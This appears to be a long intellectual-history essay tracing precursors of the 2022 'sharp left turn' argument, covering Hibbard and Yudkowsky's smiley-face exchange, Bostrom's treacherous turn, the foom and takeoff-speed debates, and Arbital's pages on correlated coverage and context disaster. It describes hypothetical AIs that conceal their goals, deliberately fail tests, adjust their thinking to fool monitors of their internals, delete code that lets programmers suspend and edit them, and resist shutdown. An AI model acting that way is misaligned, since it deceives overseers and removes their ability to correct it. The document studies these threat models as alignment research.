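This was Hibbard's best argument. Continued feedback gives a system information its first training set lacked, and he was right that an intelligent machine could learn what people mean by "human". But his design rewards signs of agreement, so the machine might aim at real agreement or at anything that produces the signs. Yudkowsky had already suggested that tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" could produce the signs without real agreement. Hibbard's second layer of learning does not settle which of the two the machine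 would aim at, and in 2006 neither man had a system on which to test his answer.

Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that his idea was flawed because the AI would maximize its reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. This was not the flaw at issue in the smiley face argument, which he now considered moot. In 2003 Yudkowsky had objected that a drug would satisfy the machine as well as mannequins would, and Hibbard's concession is much closer to the point about the drug.

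### Smiles, frowns and the number of possible concepts

In *Magical Categories* (August 2008), Yudkowsky turned the emails into a general argument for readers of Overcoming Bias. He imagined an AI trained on a small set of cases that its makers had labelled positive or negative. The AI later "grows up into a superintelligence" and encounters new, unlabelled cases. The table groups his examples and shows two ways of classifying them.

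| Cases | Label in training | Classification the makers want | Another classification that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three smiles | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| One new smile | None | Positive | Positive |
| New frowns and cats, galaxies and nanofactories | None | Negative | Negative |
| Two molecular smiley faces | None | Negative | Positive |

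The two classifications agree on every training example, so a perfect score in training is equally good evidence for both. They disagree only about objects that did not exist during training. Yudkowsky argued that the AI's method of induction determines which classification it will adopt, while its makers' preferences determine which is correct.

He then counted the alternatives. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. A concept, in his sense, is any rule that sorts all of those images into positive and negative, so the number of concepts is 2 raised to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

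The effect of such numbers is easier to see with an image of 2 by 2 pixels. There are 16 possible images and 2¹⁶, or 65,536, concepts. Each label rules out half of the remaining concepts, so 64 still fit after ten labels. For any of the six unlabelled images, 32 of those concepts classify it as positive and 32 as negative, so the ten labels alone provide no information about it. A system can generalize only if it has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some concepts over others that fit the data equally well. Without one, Yudkowsky noted, it would need an example of every possible image.

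The count shows that the outcome depends on the system's inductive bias, but not that the bias will favour molecular smiley faces. A system with the right bias could learn the intended concept from a handful of pictures. The same arithmetic applies to factual concepts, such as "contains a tank", which people and machines do learn. So Yudkowsky needed another reason to expect trouble with values in particular.

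Yudkowsky's reason was that the boundary of a concept like "smile", as people use it to describe what they want, depends on many of their other values. Hibbard finds it obvious that a molecular smiley face doesn't count because he knows he does not want the galaxy filled with them. Some of the relevant values may never have influenced the labels. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American whose life support became the subject of a long legal dispute. Labelled pictures of living and dead people from Ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody there was on life support and the labellers would have had no reason to consider the question.

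Adding molecular smiley faces to the training set with a negative label would deal with one known mistake, but Yudkowsky doubted that people could think of most of the borderline cases in advance. He called the problem solvable but "unpatchable", and left the deeper solutions for another time.

### Two reasons for early good behaviour

Near the end of the post, Yudkowsky supposes that Hibbard succeeds and the AI learns a concept that covers exactly the human facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. Yudkowsky still expects a disaster. The AI would "appear to work correctly during its childhood", when it was too weak to get smiles except by pleasing its programmers. As a superintelligence, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start copying them.

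In the 2006 chapter the AI fails because it has learned the wrong concept, whereas in this passage of the 2008 post it has learned the right concept but fails because real human smiles were a poor thing to maximize. Yudkowsky predicts that both AIs would behave well at first and catastrophically later, so watching a weak AI would not reveal which mistake its makers had made.

In Yudkowsky's account, the AI pleases people while it is weak because nothing else within its power would produce more smiles. It need not know that it is in training, and it could describe its goals honestly if asked. An early commenter on the post found this explanation incomplete. The commenter argued that if the AI's satisfaction rises in proportion to the number of smiles, the few it gets from pleasing its programmers are trivial compared with the number it could make later by copying faces. Once the AI recognizes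 this, its main motive for behaving well would be to trick the programmers. It might avoid producing smiles in disturbing ways so that they would believe it had understood the morality behind their training.

The 2003 email contains both explanations. An AI that physically cannot replace people with mannequins lacks the option, while one that calculates it would lose the battle has considered the option and is waiting. If an AI lacks options, its makers may be able to expose the error by testing it with convincing simulated power. If it is concealing its aims, it has a reason to behave well whenever it suspects a test.

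Concealment also requires more of the AI. It must understand that people could stop it, foresee a time when they could not, and care enough about that future to give up something now. The same AI could plausibly start with no harmful options and later, once it could foresee having them, have a motive to hide its interest in them.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the concealment explanation widely known. In chapter 8 he considers a seemingly cautious plan in which an AI's makers keep it in a closed environment and release it only if it is consistently cooperative. Bostrom argues that this plan is flawed because good behaviour in confinement serves almost any goal. An AI with unfriendly goals will also cooperate, because it wants to get out. He adds that such an AI might deliberately fail some of the harder tests to hide how capable it has become, and might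 adjust its thinking if it suspected that its makers were monitoring its internal workings.

In his definition, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and does so more as it gets smarter. When it is strong enough, it strikes without warning, takes control and begins to remake the world to suit its final goals. Those goals stay the same, but the best way to pursue them changes.

Bostrom also describes how people might come to trust such a system. He imagines years in which AI takes over cars, trains, household robots and military vehicles. Investigators trace the early accidents to errors of judgement by systems that were not clever enough, and better systems have fewer accidents. People infer that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is, which may be true of weak systems but not of strong ones. By the time somebody builds a system that could become superintelligent, a long record supports this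 rule, and the people who warned against it have a long record of false alarms.

Bostrom warned against reading the phrase "treacherous turn" too narrowly, though it suggests deliberate deceit. One of his examples is an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first the only way is to give helpful answers, be pleasant and earn money, and the sponsor grows more satisfied as the AI improves. Once the AI is intelligent enough, it discovers that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. It has concealed nothing, because it had not thought of the electrodes before. "Magical Categories" gives the same explanation. Elsewhere in the chapter, Bostrom describes an AI that is given the goal of making people smile and achieves it by paralysing their facial muscles.

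### The 2022 claims in these texts

By August 2006, Yudkowsky had therefore stated most of part 3, that earlier good behaviour fails as capabilities grow. His email of May 2003, sent 17 years before GPT-3, contained the core of part 7, that good behaviour beforehand is weak evidence. Arbital, a website that published explanations of AI safety ideas, later described the problem in general terms on its page *Context disaster*. Bostrom's story about vehicles is the closest match to Soares's more specific warning that improving results would create false confidence.

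The match is weaker for part 5, in which the incentive to survive overrides trained restraints. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that a superhuman AI with the wrong goals might resist correction, and Bostrom thought that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown. But in Soares's OpenMind story, the shutdown training works until the turn, and the AI starts deceiving people only afterwards. In Bostrom's concealment story, the deception comes first, and there is no working restraint to override. Bostrom even allowed that an AI might let its makers shut it down if it expected them to give their next system a similar goal.

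Part 2, the claim that the leap does not need recursive self-improvement, is absent from the 2003 exchange. Yudkowsky (2003) told Hibbard on 10 May that programs incapable of rapid recursive self-improvement were not the kind of AI he worried about. By August 2006 he was also listing other ways an AI's abilities might jump.

Nobody in the exchange used contraception as an example, so part 6 is missing too. However, Hibbard wrote on 15 June 2006 that natural selection is an example of reinforcement learning, because survival and reproduction reinforce some mutations and not others. This resembles the premise missing from Yudkowsky's 2007 posts, that training an AI is like evolving an organism. Hibbard offered the example as evidence that reinforcement learning can produce intelligence, and he drew no conclusion about whether its products would share the goal behind the reinforcement.

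The older texts differ most from those of 2022 on part 4, the cause of the failure, though the 2006 chapter does contrast beliefs with goals. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI built before Copernicus need not have kept believing that the Sun orbits the Earth, because it could learn better from evidence. An AI whose programmers had built in a political system would have no such way to reconsider it. His distinction between telling things apart and classifying them also implies that greater intelligence will not supply the intended category. Yudkowsky drew a similar contrast between beliefs and goals in item 21 of his 2022 list.

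Both of the older contrasts, however, assume that people install the goal. Hibbard's engineers train a recognizer and attach it to a separate machine, which then pursues whatever the recognizer accepts, as instructed. In the 2022 argument, a single training process produces both the abilities and the goal, so nobody installs the goal. Hibbard's engineers could test the recognizer on a molecular smiley face before attaching it, but developers in the 2022 argument may have no separate component to test.

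Yudkowsky also described the difficulty differently in 2008, writing that the real problem of Friendly AI is "one of communication", of conveying where the boundary of a category like "good" lies. He wrote that novices think the problem is coercing a machine that has desires of its own. The AI in Soares's argument could understand the boundary of "good" perfectly and still ignore it. Readers later disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's older texts were about an AI understanding human values or caring about them.

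## 2008 to 2018: Arguments for a sudden jump in AI capability

When Yudkowsky warned Hibbard about smiley faces, he assumed that an AI would one day become far stronger than its trainers. He separately debated how fast that could happen with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later joined the dispute. Yudkowsky expected a discontinuous takeoff, a rise in AI capability much faster than earlier trends would suggest. In 2008 his main reason was that an AI could rewrite itself. By 2017 he was also arguing that ordinary research could produce a sudden gain even if the AI did not rewrite itself, a claim that is part 2 of the 2022 argument.

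### Self-improvement in the 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. "Foom" was their shorthand for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines.

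Yudkowsky described history as layers of optimization. Natural selection shaped the human brain, people invented science, and science produced better tools. People used those tools to do more science, but they could not use them to redesign the brain. An AI that could rewrite its own code would not have this limit. Yudkowsky thought its progress would either stall early or accelerate sharply, because steady growth would require improvements to become harder to find at almost exactly the rate at which the AI became better at finding them.

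Hanson answered with an imaginary company, UberTool, that would use its tools to improve its tools and keep the improvements to itself until its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few teams have had such a head start, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that effective tools require thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

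Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak. A better text editor may save an engineer time, but it doesn't change the engineer's brain. Yudkowsky used "recursivity" for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement, and he believed differences in recursivity largely explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

Hanson agreed that one competitor sometimes leaves the rest far behind. For example, our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth. But farming and industry spread more evenly, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily between rivals. He also expected AI to need a lot of accumulated knowledge, and he praised Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand, for taking that need seriously. If most of an AI's ability comes from content that many organizations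 produce and trade, no single system can get far ahead by improving its own design.

Hanson also expected rapid change. In June 2008 he had listed four earlier jumps in the rate of growth: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. From these he estimated that the next transition would take a few years at most, and that the world economy would then double every week to month. He called this an outside view, meaning an estimate based on similar past events rather than the details of the case. He objected that nobody had tested Yudkowsky's abstractions. He thought people should try out a new concept on subjects they know well before relying on it for unfamiliar ones.

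### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky gave his fullest reply in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked what return an AI would get from using its thinking to improve its thinking, and compared this to the first nuclear reactor, started in Chicago in December 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. The Chicago reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes because some neutrons appeared only after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI's growth would likewise depend on both the size of its returns and how soon it could reinvest them.

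Yudkowsky considered the view that the returns are too small to sustain growth. Suppose an amount of work *w* improves an AI by only log(*w*). If *w* is 1,000, the gain is 6.908 (using natural logarithms). If the AI adds that gain to its work and tries again, the gain rises only to 6.915, and further rounds barely increase it. On a second view, which Yudkowsky roughly attributed to Hanson, *k* is slightly above 1 and AI speeds up the whole economy gradually. Yudkowsky expected *k* to be well above 1, with short delays, so that a single AI could outgrow everyone else.

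Yudkowsky also considered what would happen if faster computers sped up the research that produces them. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers were programs running on those computers, the first doubling would take 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5, and the speed would become infinite after 36 months. He used this example to argue that a growth rate measured while researchers stay the same is a poor guide to what happens when they improve too. He did not believe it as a forecast, and he expected better algorithms to matter more than faster chips. He conceded that such models are hard to fit to limited data and that his own predictions were only qualitative.

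### The hominid argument

Yudkowsky used human evolution as evidence about the size of the returns. The table gives his main figures. *Australopithecus* was an early relative of humans with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, and *Homo erectus* came between it and modern humans.

| Figure | Inference |
|---|---|
| Humans have about four times the brain volume of chimpanzees and six times the prefrontal cortex | A large gain in ability did not require a hundredfold increase in hardware |
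| About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans | Later improvements did not take ten times as long as earlier ones |
| The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy | Extra thinking was valuable enough to justify a high cost |
| A few hundred thousand generations separate humans from chimpanzees | Selection had time to modify the ape brain but not to build a mostly new organ |

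A critic could object that the choice of fossils is arbitrary and that nobody has measured how much cognitive progress each interval contains. Yudkowsky accepted that this progress is hard to quantify, so he looked for other signs of diminishing returns. If a mutation had let the brain do the same work more efficiently, and extra thinking had been of little use, brains should have shrunk, but they grew. If each improvement had been much harder to reach than the last, other species should have nearly caught up with humans, and none has.

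He also reused the formulas for the spread of a mutation from his 2007 posts. Halving a mutation's advantage halves its chance of spreading and doubles the time it takes to spread. If improvements to the brain had brought ever smaller advantages, most of them would never have spread. He allowed one exception. Mates may have strongly preferred partners who were even slightly more intelligent, in which case a small gain in intelligence could have led to many more offspring.

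Yudkowsky then considered whether selection on the brain might have become perhaps a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus*. If so, the last stage of human evolution looks impressive because so much selection went into it, and the return on each unit of selection may only have been steady. Steady returns were enough for his argument, because natural selection improved brains from outside without itself improving, while an AI would get the same returns from improving itself.

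A harder objection is that humans gained a one-time advantage when they became able to pass on knowledge through speech and writing. Their discoveries accumulate across billions of people, while a chimpanzee's discoveries mostly die with it. Much of the difference between what humans and chimpanzees have achieved may therefore come from culture rather than better individual brains. An AI somewhat more intelligent than a human would not gain a second advantage of this kind. Yudkowsky later recalled that Hanson had explained the human case this way, and Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* made a cultural explanation central to its reply to Soares.

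Yudkowsky replied that humans may be only 1% of the way over the threshold, since AIs could copy themselves and transfer whole skills directly. He then gave his opponent's answer, that moving from no accumulation to a little may be worth far more than moving from a little to a lot. He admitted that the growth record cannot easily settle this. But he was "extremely skeptical" that every big threshold lies in the past when people still cannot rewrite their own code or move onto larger hardware. That is a reasonable doubt about the objection, but he did not estimate how much the next threshold would be worth.

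The 2013 paper also contains the idea of reach in part 1, that abilities can work far outside the situations that produced them. Yudkowsky found it amazing that brains which evolved to make bows and arrows can program computers. Soares made the same point in 2022 with rocket engineering, but Yudkowsky used his example to show that human brains are badly suited to modern work and so leave a lot of room for improvement.

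### AlphaGo Zero and gains without self-improvement

In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might take off simply because somebody runs it on vastly more computing power, as a nuclear pile becomes critical when workers add more of the same bricks. In a note, he explains that he means a design already capable of significant self-improvement. The passage can look like part 2, but the extra hardware starts the self-improvement and does not replace it.

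The clearer statement is "AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate", which Yudkowsky published on MIRI's blog in October 2017. The AI company DeepMind had just announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions had learned partly from the games of human experts. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, learned by playing against itself, and within three days surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

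Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson because one laboratory had used a simple design, discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go, and produced a stronger player. He also cited the speed of progress, since only about two years earlier no program had come close to beating a professional in an even game. He wrote that most of his 2008 case had concerned self-improvement, and that progress in Go showed that gains resembling foom do not even require it. AlphaGo Zero's play against itself was not self-improvement in the 2008 sense, because human engineers wrote the training procedure and the program did not redesign it.

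Hanson replied within days that computer science has long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists better than any person, and linear regression predicts better than human judgement on many problems. No limited set of such tools has come close to general intelligence. In his view, AlphaGo Zero was one more tool, and it gave little evidence of how many more a general AI would need.

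Part 2 was therefore in print in October 2017, before GPT-3 and more than four years before Soares's note about recursive self-improvement. The 2017 version was narrower than the 2022 claim, though. AlphaGo Zero excelled at the game it had trained on, which has exact rules and a clear winner, whereas Soares describes an AI that masters fields it never trained on. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2017 that AlphaGo was not a general AI, and his only example of a leap across many fields was still the human one.

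Yudkowsky wrote the essay after seeing AlphaGo Zero's skill at Go, so he may have adapted his claim to fit it. His emphasis had certainly changed, since in 2003 he had told Hibbard that programs incapable of rapid self-improvement did not worry him. But his 2006 chapter already listed other ways an AI's abilities might jump, so AlphaGo Zero gave him an example of an idea he already had. The essay also can't have been a response to well-behaved language models, which did not yet exist.

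### Christiano's "Takeoff speeds" and the AI Impacts review

In "Takeoff speeds" (February 2018), Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy grows now, so even a slow takeoff would be a drastic change. He thought a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one because before anybody builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which will already have transformed the economy. He likewise argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before one that is great at it.

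*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a reader's response to Christiano, notes that human evolution had by then become the standard evidence for a sudden jump. Christiano answered that natural selection had not been optimizing for what humans are good at. A chimpanzee's reproductive success depends very little on designing technology, doing science or passing on culture, so simple changes to a chimpanzee might bring large gains in these abilities. Humans are better than chimpanzees at the tasks chimpanzees did evolve for, but by a less dramatic margin. What selection favours can also change quickly when a species or its surroundings change. Christiano expected nothing similar in AI research as a whole, because developers want useful systems at every stage and will make the easy improvements as they go.

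This objection weakens the later use of the hominid argument more than the 2013 version. In 2013 Yudkowsky needed to show only that returns did not diminish steeply, because self-improvement would cause the explosion. He had also already allowed that selection might suddenly have focused on the brain. The later version does not rely on self-improvement, so it needs the human case to show that steady outside pressure can produce a sudden leap. If selection began to favour culture only late on, the pressure was not steady, and the human case is a poor model for AI systems that developers have been trying to make useful from the start.

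Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, examined the reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He suggested that culture may become useful abruptly regardless of what selection favors. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, a chain of copying lasts about 10 steps on average, and at 95% it lasts about 20. Because this small gain in accuracy doubles how long a discovery survives, a species might quickly go from almost no culture to a great deal. He also doubted that developers will pursue every simple and powerful change, because they may spend long periods looking in the wrong place.

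Ngo put about 50% probability on the claim that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had favoured culture all along, and about 30% on the claim that developers will continually make the changes that matter. One commenter pointed out that Christiano needs both claims to be true, which has only about a 15% chance if they are independent. Ngo called his numbers very rough and moved only slightly towards a fast takeoff. Another commenter defended Christiano by arguing that the optimizer's skill doesn't matter. On this view, even a clumsy process will improve AI systems gradually if it keeps selecting for usefulness, whereas evolution was selecting for reproduction.

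AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, published a review in the same month as Christiano's essay. Katja Grace, its lead author, measured a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. Her main counterargument to the argument from human evolution resembled Christiano's. She responded to the argument for an intelligence explosion by noting that feedback loops are common and rarely grow strong enough to dominate everything else. The review also discussed jumps that need no self-improvement. For example, a single system might go from weak to very capable during training, much faster than developers normally advance from one system to the next. Grace found no argument that raised the probability of a large jump far above the low rate for technologies in general, though she described the question as open. By early 2018,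 both supporters and critics were treating self-improvement as one of several possible causes of a jump.

### Goals during the jump

Yudkowsky kept the speed of a takeoff separate from what the AI would want. Early in the debate that he and Hanson later collected, Hanson called an innovation "unfriendly" if it let one competitor dominate the others. Yudkowsky objected that he himself used the word for an AI's terminal values (what it wants for its own sake) and its final behaviour, so a mind more powerful than any other could still be friendly. In the 2013 paper, he asked readers to set aside an AI's preferences while studying its growth, and wrote that a hard takeoff is "not necessarily a bad thing, nor inevitably a good one".

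He could separate the two because he expected goals to survive the jump. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) explains why with the example of Gandhi, who does not want to kill people and so would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to. An AI should likewise reject any change to its code that would give it different goals, provided it can foresee that effect. The 2013 paper applies this to good and bad goals alike. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips will not rewrite itself to want something nicer, because that would lead to fewer paperclips, and an AI that starts with good preferences will keep them.

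On this account, the jump makes an AI with a wrong goal dangerous by giving it the power to act on that goal, while an AI with the right goal stays safe. In Soares's OpenMind story, by contrast, the jump reveals that the shutdown training was shallow. None of the 2008, 2010 or 2013 texts describes a trained restraint that works for a while and then fails.

Preserving a goal was still a difficult engineering task. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that a self-modifying AI might have to make a million changes to its code, one after another, without a single catastrophic error. Three years later, Yudkowsky suggested that careful programmers might make their AI prove that each change kept its standard for choosing actions, which would slow it down compared with the AIs of less careful rivals. An AI that really had good values could therefore lose them during the jump through a mistake in its own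 redesign, whereas on Soares's account the AI never had the goal its developers thought they saw.

The 2010 paper comes close to part 3 in one respect. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that many AI designs "may initially appear safe" and that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it became powerful, since people would destroy it if they knew it was unsafe. After the jump, its earlier good behaviour would prove misleading. But this AI already has a settled goal and is hiding it, as in the treacherous turn that Bostrom described four years later.

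The 2010 paper's example of an unsafe AI is one that develops under evolutionary pressure. The paper predicts that selection would give this AI values that maximize reproductive fitness, so it would prefer to spend resources on reproduction rather than on supporting humans. In 2007 Yudkowsky had argued that selection for fitness gave humans many other desires, and in 2022 he expected training to miss its target in a similar way. The 2010 example may refer to programs that compete and copy themselves without end, for which selection never stops. Even so, the paper does not suggest that such programs might end up with other values.

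The texts of 2017 and 2018 add little about values. AlphaGo Zero had the same objective, winning at Go, before and after its rapid gain. Christiano concluded that a slow takeoff would give people some time to experiment with different approaches to safety. Those experiments would be informative only if the weaker systems resembled the stronger ones that followed. Part 7, the claim that early good behaviour is weak evidence, therefore depends partly on the speed of takeoff.

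One remark in the 2013 paper could have connected the growth of human intelligence with the change in human goals. Yudkowsky notes that the mathematician John von Neumann, his usual example of extreme intelligence, had only one child. Six years earlier he had used contraception to argue that people do not pursue fitness, so he could have said that the most capable products of natural selection had turned their abilities to other ends. He instead used the remark as a caution about measurement, since better thinking does not always lead to more descendants.

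## 2015 to 2018: Why accurate beliefs might generalize and good values might not

Part 4 of the 2022 argument explains why an AI's skills should carry over to new situations when its goals do not. In the takeoff debate, Yudkowsky assumed that goals would survive the jump, so he needed no such explanation. His emails to Hibbard contain only pieces of one. He came much closer on Arbital, where he wrote many of the pages on AI alignment. The main text is a short page there titled *Correlated coverage*.

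### Questions of fact and questions of value

Yudkowsky says a domain has correlated coverage if an AI that handles many of its problems the way people want is likely to handle all of them that way. His positive example is human skill at answering factual questions. Natural selection shaped people to run across the savanna, recognize poisonous plants and work out which rivals were plotting against them. It never selected anyone for physics, yet people later discovered general relativity. Yudkowsky grants that the brain is complicated and that people first had to adopt cultural rules about how to do science. But he thinks forming accurate beliefs has a central idea, "Bayesian updating plus simplicity prior", and that natural selection built something like it into people by accident.

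A prior is the probability a person gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and a simplicity prior gives simpler hypotheses a higher one. Updating means multiplying the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave the observation. Suppose a forager thinks it four times as likely that all red berries are poisonous as that only some are. She then sees someone eat a red berry and stay well, which had a 1% chance if all are poisonous and a 50% chance if only some are. Her odds change from 4 to 1 in favour of the simple rule to about 12 to 1 against it. An astronomer can use the same calculation on measurements of starlight, because it doesn't depend on the subject.

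Yudkowsky's negative example is the question of which outcomes are better than others, where he finds "Humean freedom and multiple fixed points". "Humean" refers to the philosopher David Hume, who argued that no one can work out what to want by reason alone. Two agents can agree about every fact and still prefer different outcomes, so learning more facts need not make their preferences converge. Yudkowsky extends this to each item on the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake. For instance, two agents can agree that beauty matters and still disagree about what is beautiful.

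A fixed point of a procedure is anything the procedure returns unchanged. If someone enters any number into a calculator set to radians and keeps pressing the cosine key, the display settles at about 0.739. Rounding to the nearest whole number has many fixed points instead of one. It turns 3.2 into 3 and 7.9 into 8, and rounding again changes neither result. Yudkowsky's procedure is an agent's reflection on its own goals. Because the agent judges those goals by its own standards, the result depends on the starting point, as it does with rounding.

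Yudkowsky then imagines an AI that decides 1,000 issues correctly. Those issues happen to involve 12 independent aspects of human values, so the correct answers determine the AI's position on all 12. The 1,001st issue depends on a 13th aspect, so the AI's record gives no reason to expect it to decide that issue correctly.

A simpler version shows why more examples of the same kind would not help. Suppose an AI scores outcomes as *ax* + *by*, where *x* is the amount of comfort and *y* the amount of freedom, and the two are equal in every training case. Training can then determine only the sum *a* + *b*. If the sum is 10, an AI with weights of 5 and 5 fits the data perfectly, and so does one with weights of 12 and −2. More cases with equal comfort and freedom would not distinguish them. But the first AI would give an outcome with one unit of freedom and no comfort a score of 5, and the second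 would give it −2.

The same algebra applies to facts, since a training set can just as easily leave out a factual variable. But an AI that misjudges an unfamiliar berry can observe the result and update, while no observation of the world will show the second AI that −2 was the wrong score. Yudkowsky is therefore comparing a method for learning facts with a set of answers about values. Hibbard can still reply that an AI with a good general method could also learn, as a fact, what people think about the 1,001st issue. To rule out that solution, Yudkowsky must also assume that the AI will act on its own ranking of outcomes and not on its knowledge of ours.

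### Comparison with item 21

The reasoning matches item 21 of Yudkowsky's 2022 list at nearly every step.

| Step | *Correlated coverage* | Item 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | A central idea explains success on very different factual questions | Questions about the world have something like a single answer |
| Values | "Humean freedom and multiple fixed points" | "Multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints" |
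| Why good results mislead | Later problems are not drawn from the same barrel as earlier ones | A goal can fit the test cases and fail on a wider range |
| Conclusion | Look for parts of alignment that have a central idea of their own | Capabilities generalize further than alignment |

Item 21 mainly adds the idea of reality "hitting back" at false beliefs. This explains how training corrects an AI's beliefs, whereas the Arbital page explains only why a correct method would apply widely. Yudkowsky also drew different conclusions, making a forecast about AI in 2022 but mainly giving advice on Arbital about which research problems to choose.

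That advice assumes that some parts of alignment may have correlated coverage even though human values as a whole do not. One candidate is low impact, the idea that an AI should avoid changing more of the world than its task requires. Another is reasoning that would lead an AI to let people correct it. Yudkowsky hoped that wanting to be correctable might rest on a central idea, which an AI could learn without learning everything people value. He wrote that "maybe you're done" if an AI got 100 such problems right and then 1,000 more without adjustment, and a central idea seemed to explain its success.

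Yudkowsky was less hopeful in 2022. In item 23 of the list, he calls corrigibility "anti-natural" to reasoning about consequences, and cites as evidence MIRI's failure to find a coherent formula for an AI that would let people shut it down. Soares wrote without qualification that there is no "alignment well". The 2022 version of part 4 is therefore stronger than the one on Arbital, which allowed that good behaviour on many problems could be real evidence that an AI is correctable.

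The page also briefly connects the contrast with a leap in ability. Yudkowsky describes how a researcher might first plan to hard-wire a rule against killing, and later plan a long period of training against bad behaviour. The researcher eventually realizes that the training examples may not cover every bad effect, "especially if the AI gets smarter than the phase in which it was trained". Yudkowsky hoped that low impact might be simple enough to generalize across "sharp capability gains".

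### Good behaviour from a different barrel

Yudkowsky develops the barrel comparison in *Context disaster*, an Arbital page listed under his name in the site's *By Editor* index. Someone who has drawn many balls at random from a barrel can estimate what the next one will be like, but that estimate is not guaranteed to hold for a different barrel. A weak AI's behaviour is one barrel and a powerful AI's behaviour is another, so a good safety record in development does not guarantee one afterwards. Yudkowsky accepts that draws from one barrel can be informative about a similar one. General doubt about the future would equally justify worrying that electrons might change their mass on 1 January 2017, so he looks for specific reasons why the two barrels should differ and groups them under three names.

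He calls the simplest case "more options, more problems". Let *U* be the AI's score for an outcome and *V* the score people would give it, with zero for never running the AI. The option with the highest *U* has a positive *V* when the AI has few options but a negative *V* when it has many, even if *U* itself stays the same. In his example, an AI that gets smiles by being helpful learns that it could get more by giving people heroin. The example develops the smiley-face scenario he had used against Hibbard.

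In a treacherous turn, the AI already knows that its plans will end with a negative *V*, while its programmers still expect a positive one. Yudkowsky puts everything else under "revving into the red", where heavier computation makes some part of the AI behave in a way nobody has seen before. For instance, an AI might become able to consider very strange hypotheses about the universe and let tiny probabilities of enormous effects dominate its decisions.

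The contrast between facts and values is part of this explanation. Yudkowsky restricts the last category to matters with "multiple reflective fixpoints", which an AI does not get right just by becoming more accurate about facts. When discussing the wider range of options, he gives "multiple reflectively stable fixpoints" as one reason good behaviour does not automatically come with general intelligence. The phrase in item 21 differs from this one by one adjective. *Context disaster* therefore combines three of the seven parts: earlier good behaviour fails as the AI becomes more capable (part 3), partly because greater intelligence does not correct its values (part 4), so that behaviour was weak evidence (part 7).

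The philosopher John Danaher had objected that, on this view, no amount of testing could ever rule out a treacherous turn. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a stranger who promises to hand over a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a swindler steal ten billion. Testing the stranger by asking for five-dollar bills on Tuesday is pointless, because an honest person and a swindler would both hand them over. The likelihood ratio is about 1 to 1, so the test barely changes the odds that the stranger is honest. He allowed that a record of the AI's thoughts could provide better evidence, if the record began before the AI first intended to hide them. This argument applies only to an AI that is already planning around its observers, and it gives no reason to ignore the behaviour of other AIs.

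One example on the page is also closer than Bostrom's confined AI to part 5, in which the incentive to survive overrides trained restraints. Programmers install code that detects a certain class of bad thought, suspends the AI and lets them edit its goals. The code works throughout development. A more advanced version of the AI then considers the code's purpose, sees that it can only interfere with the AI's present goals, and deletes it. In Soares's OpenMind story the restraint comes from training rather than a separate block of code, but both restraints work until the AI becomes capable enough to get around them.

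*Context disaster* does not use human evolution in its argument, so it lacks part 6. In several of its examples the AI becomes powerful by improving itself, so it does not make the claim in part 2. A slow gain in ability could also produce most of the failures it describes, and Yudkowsky treats an unexpectedly fast gain as a separate way for testing to fail.

### When Yudkowsky wrote the two pages

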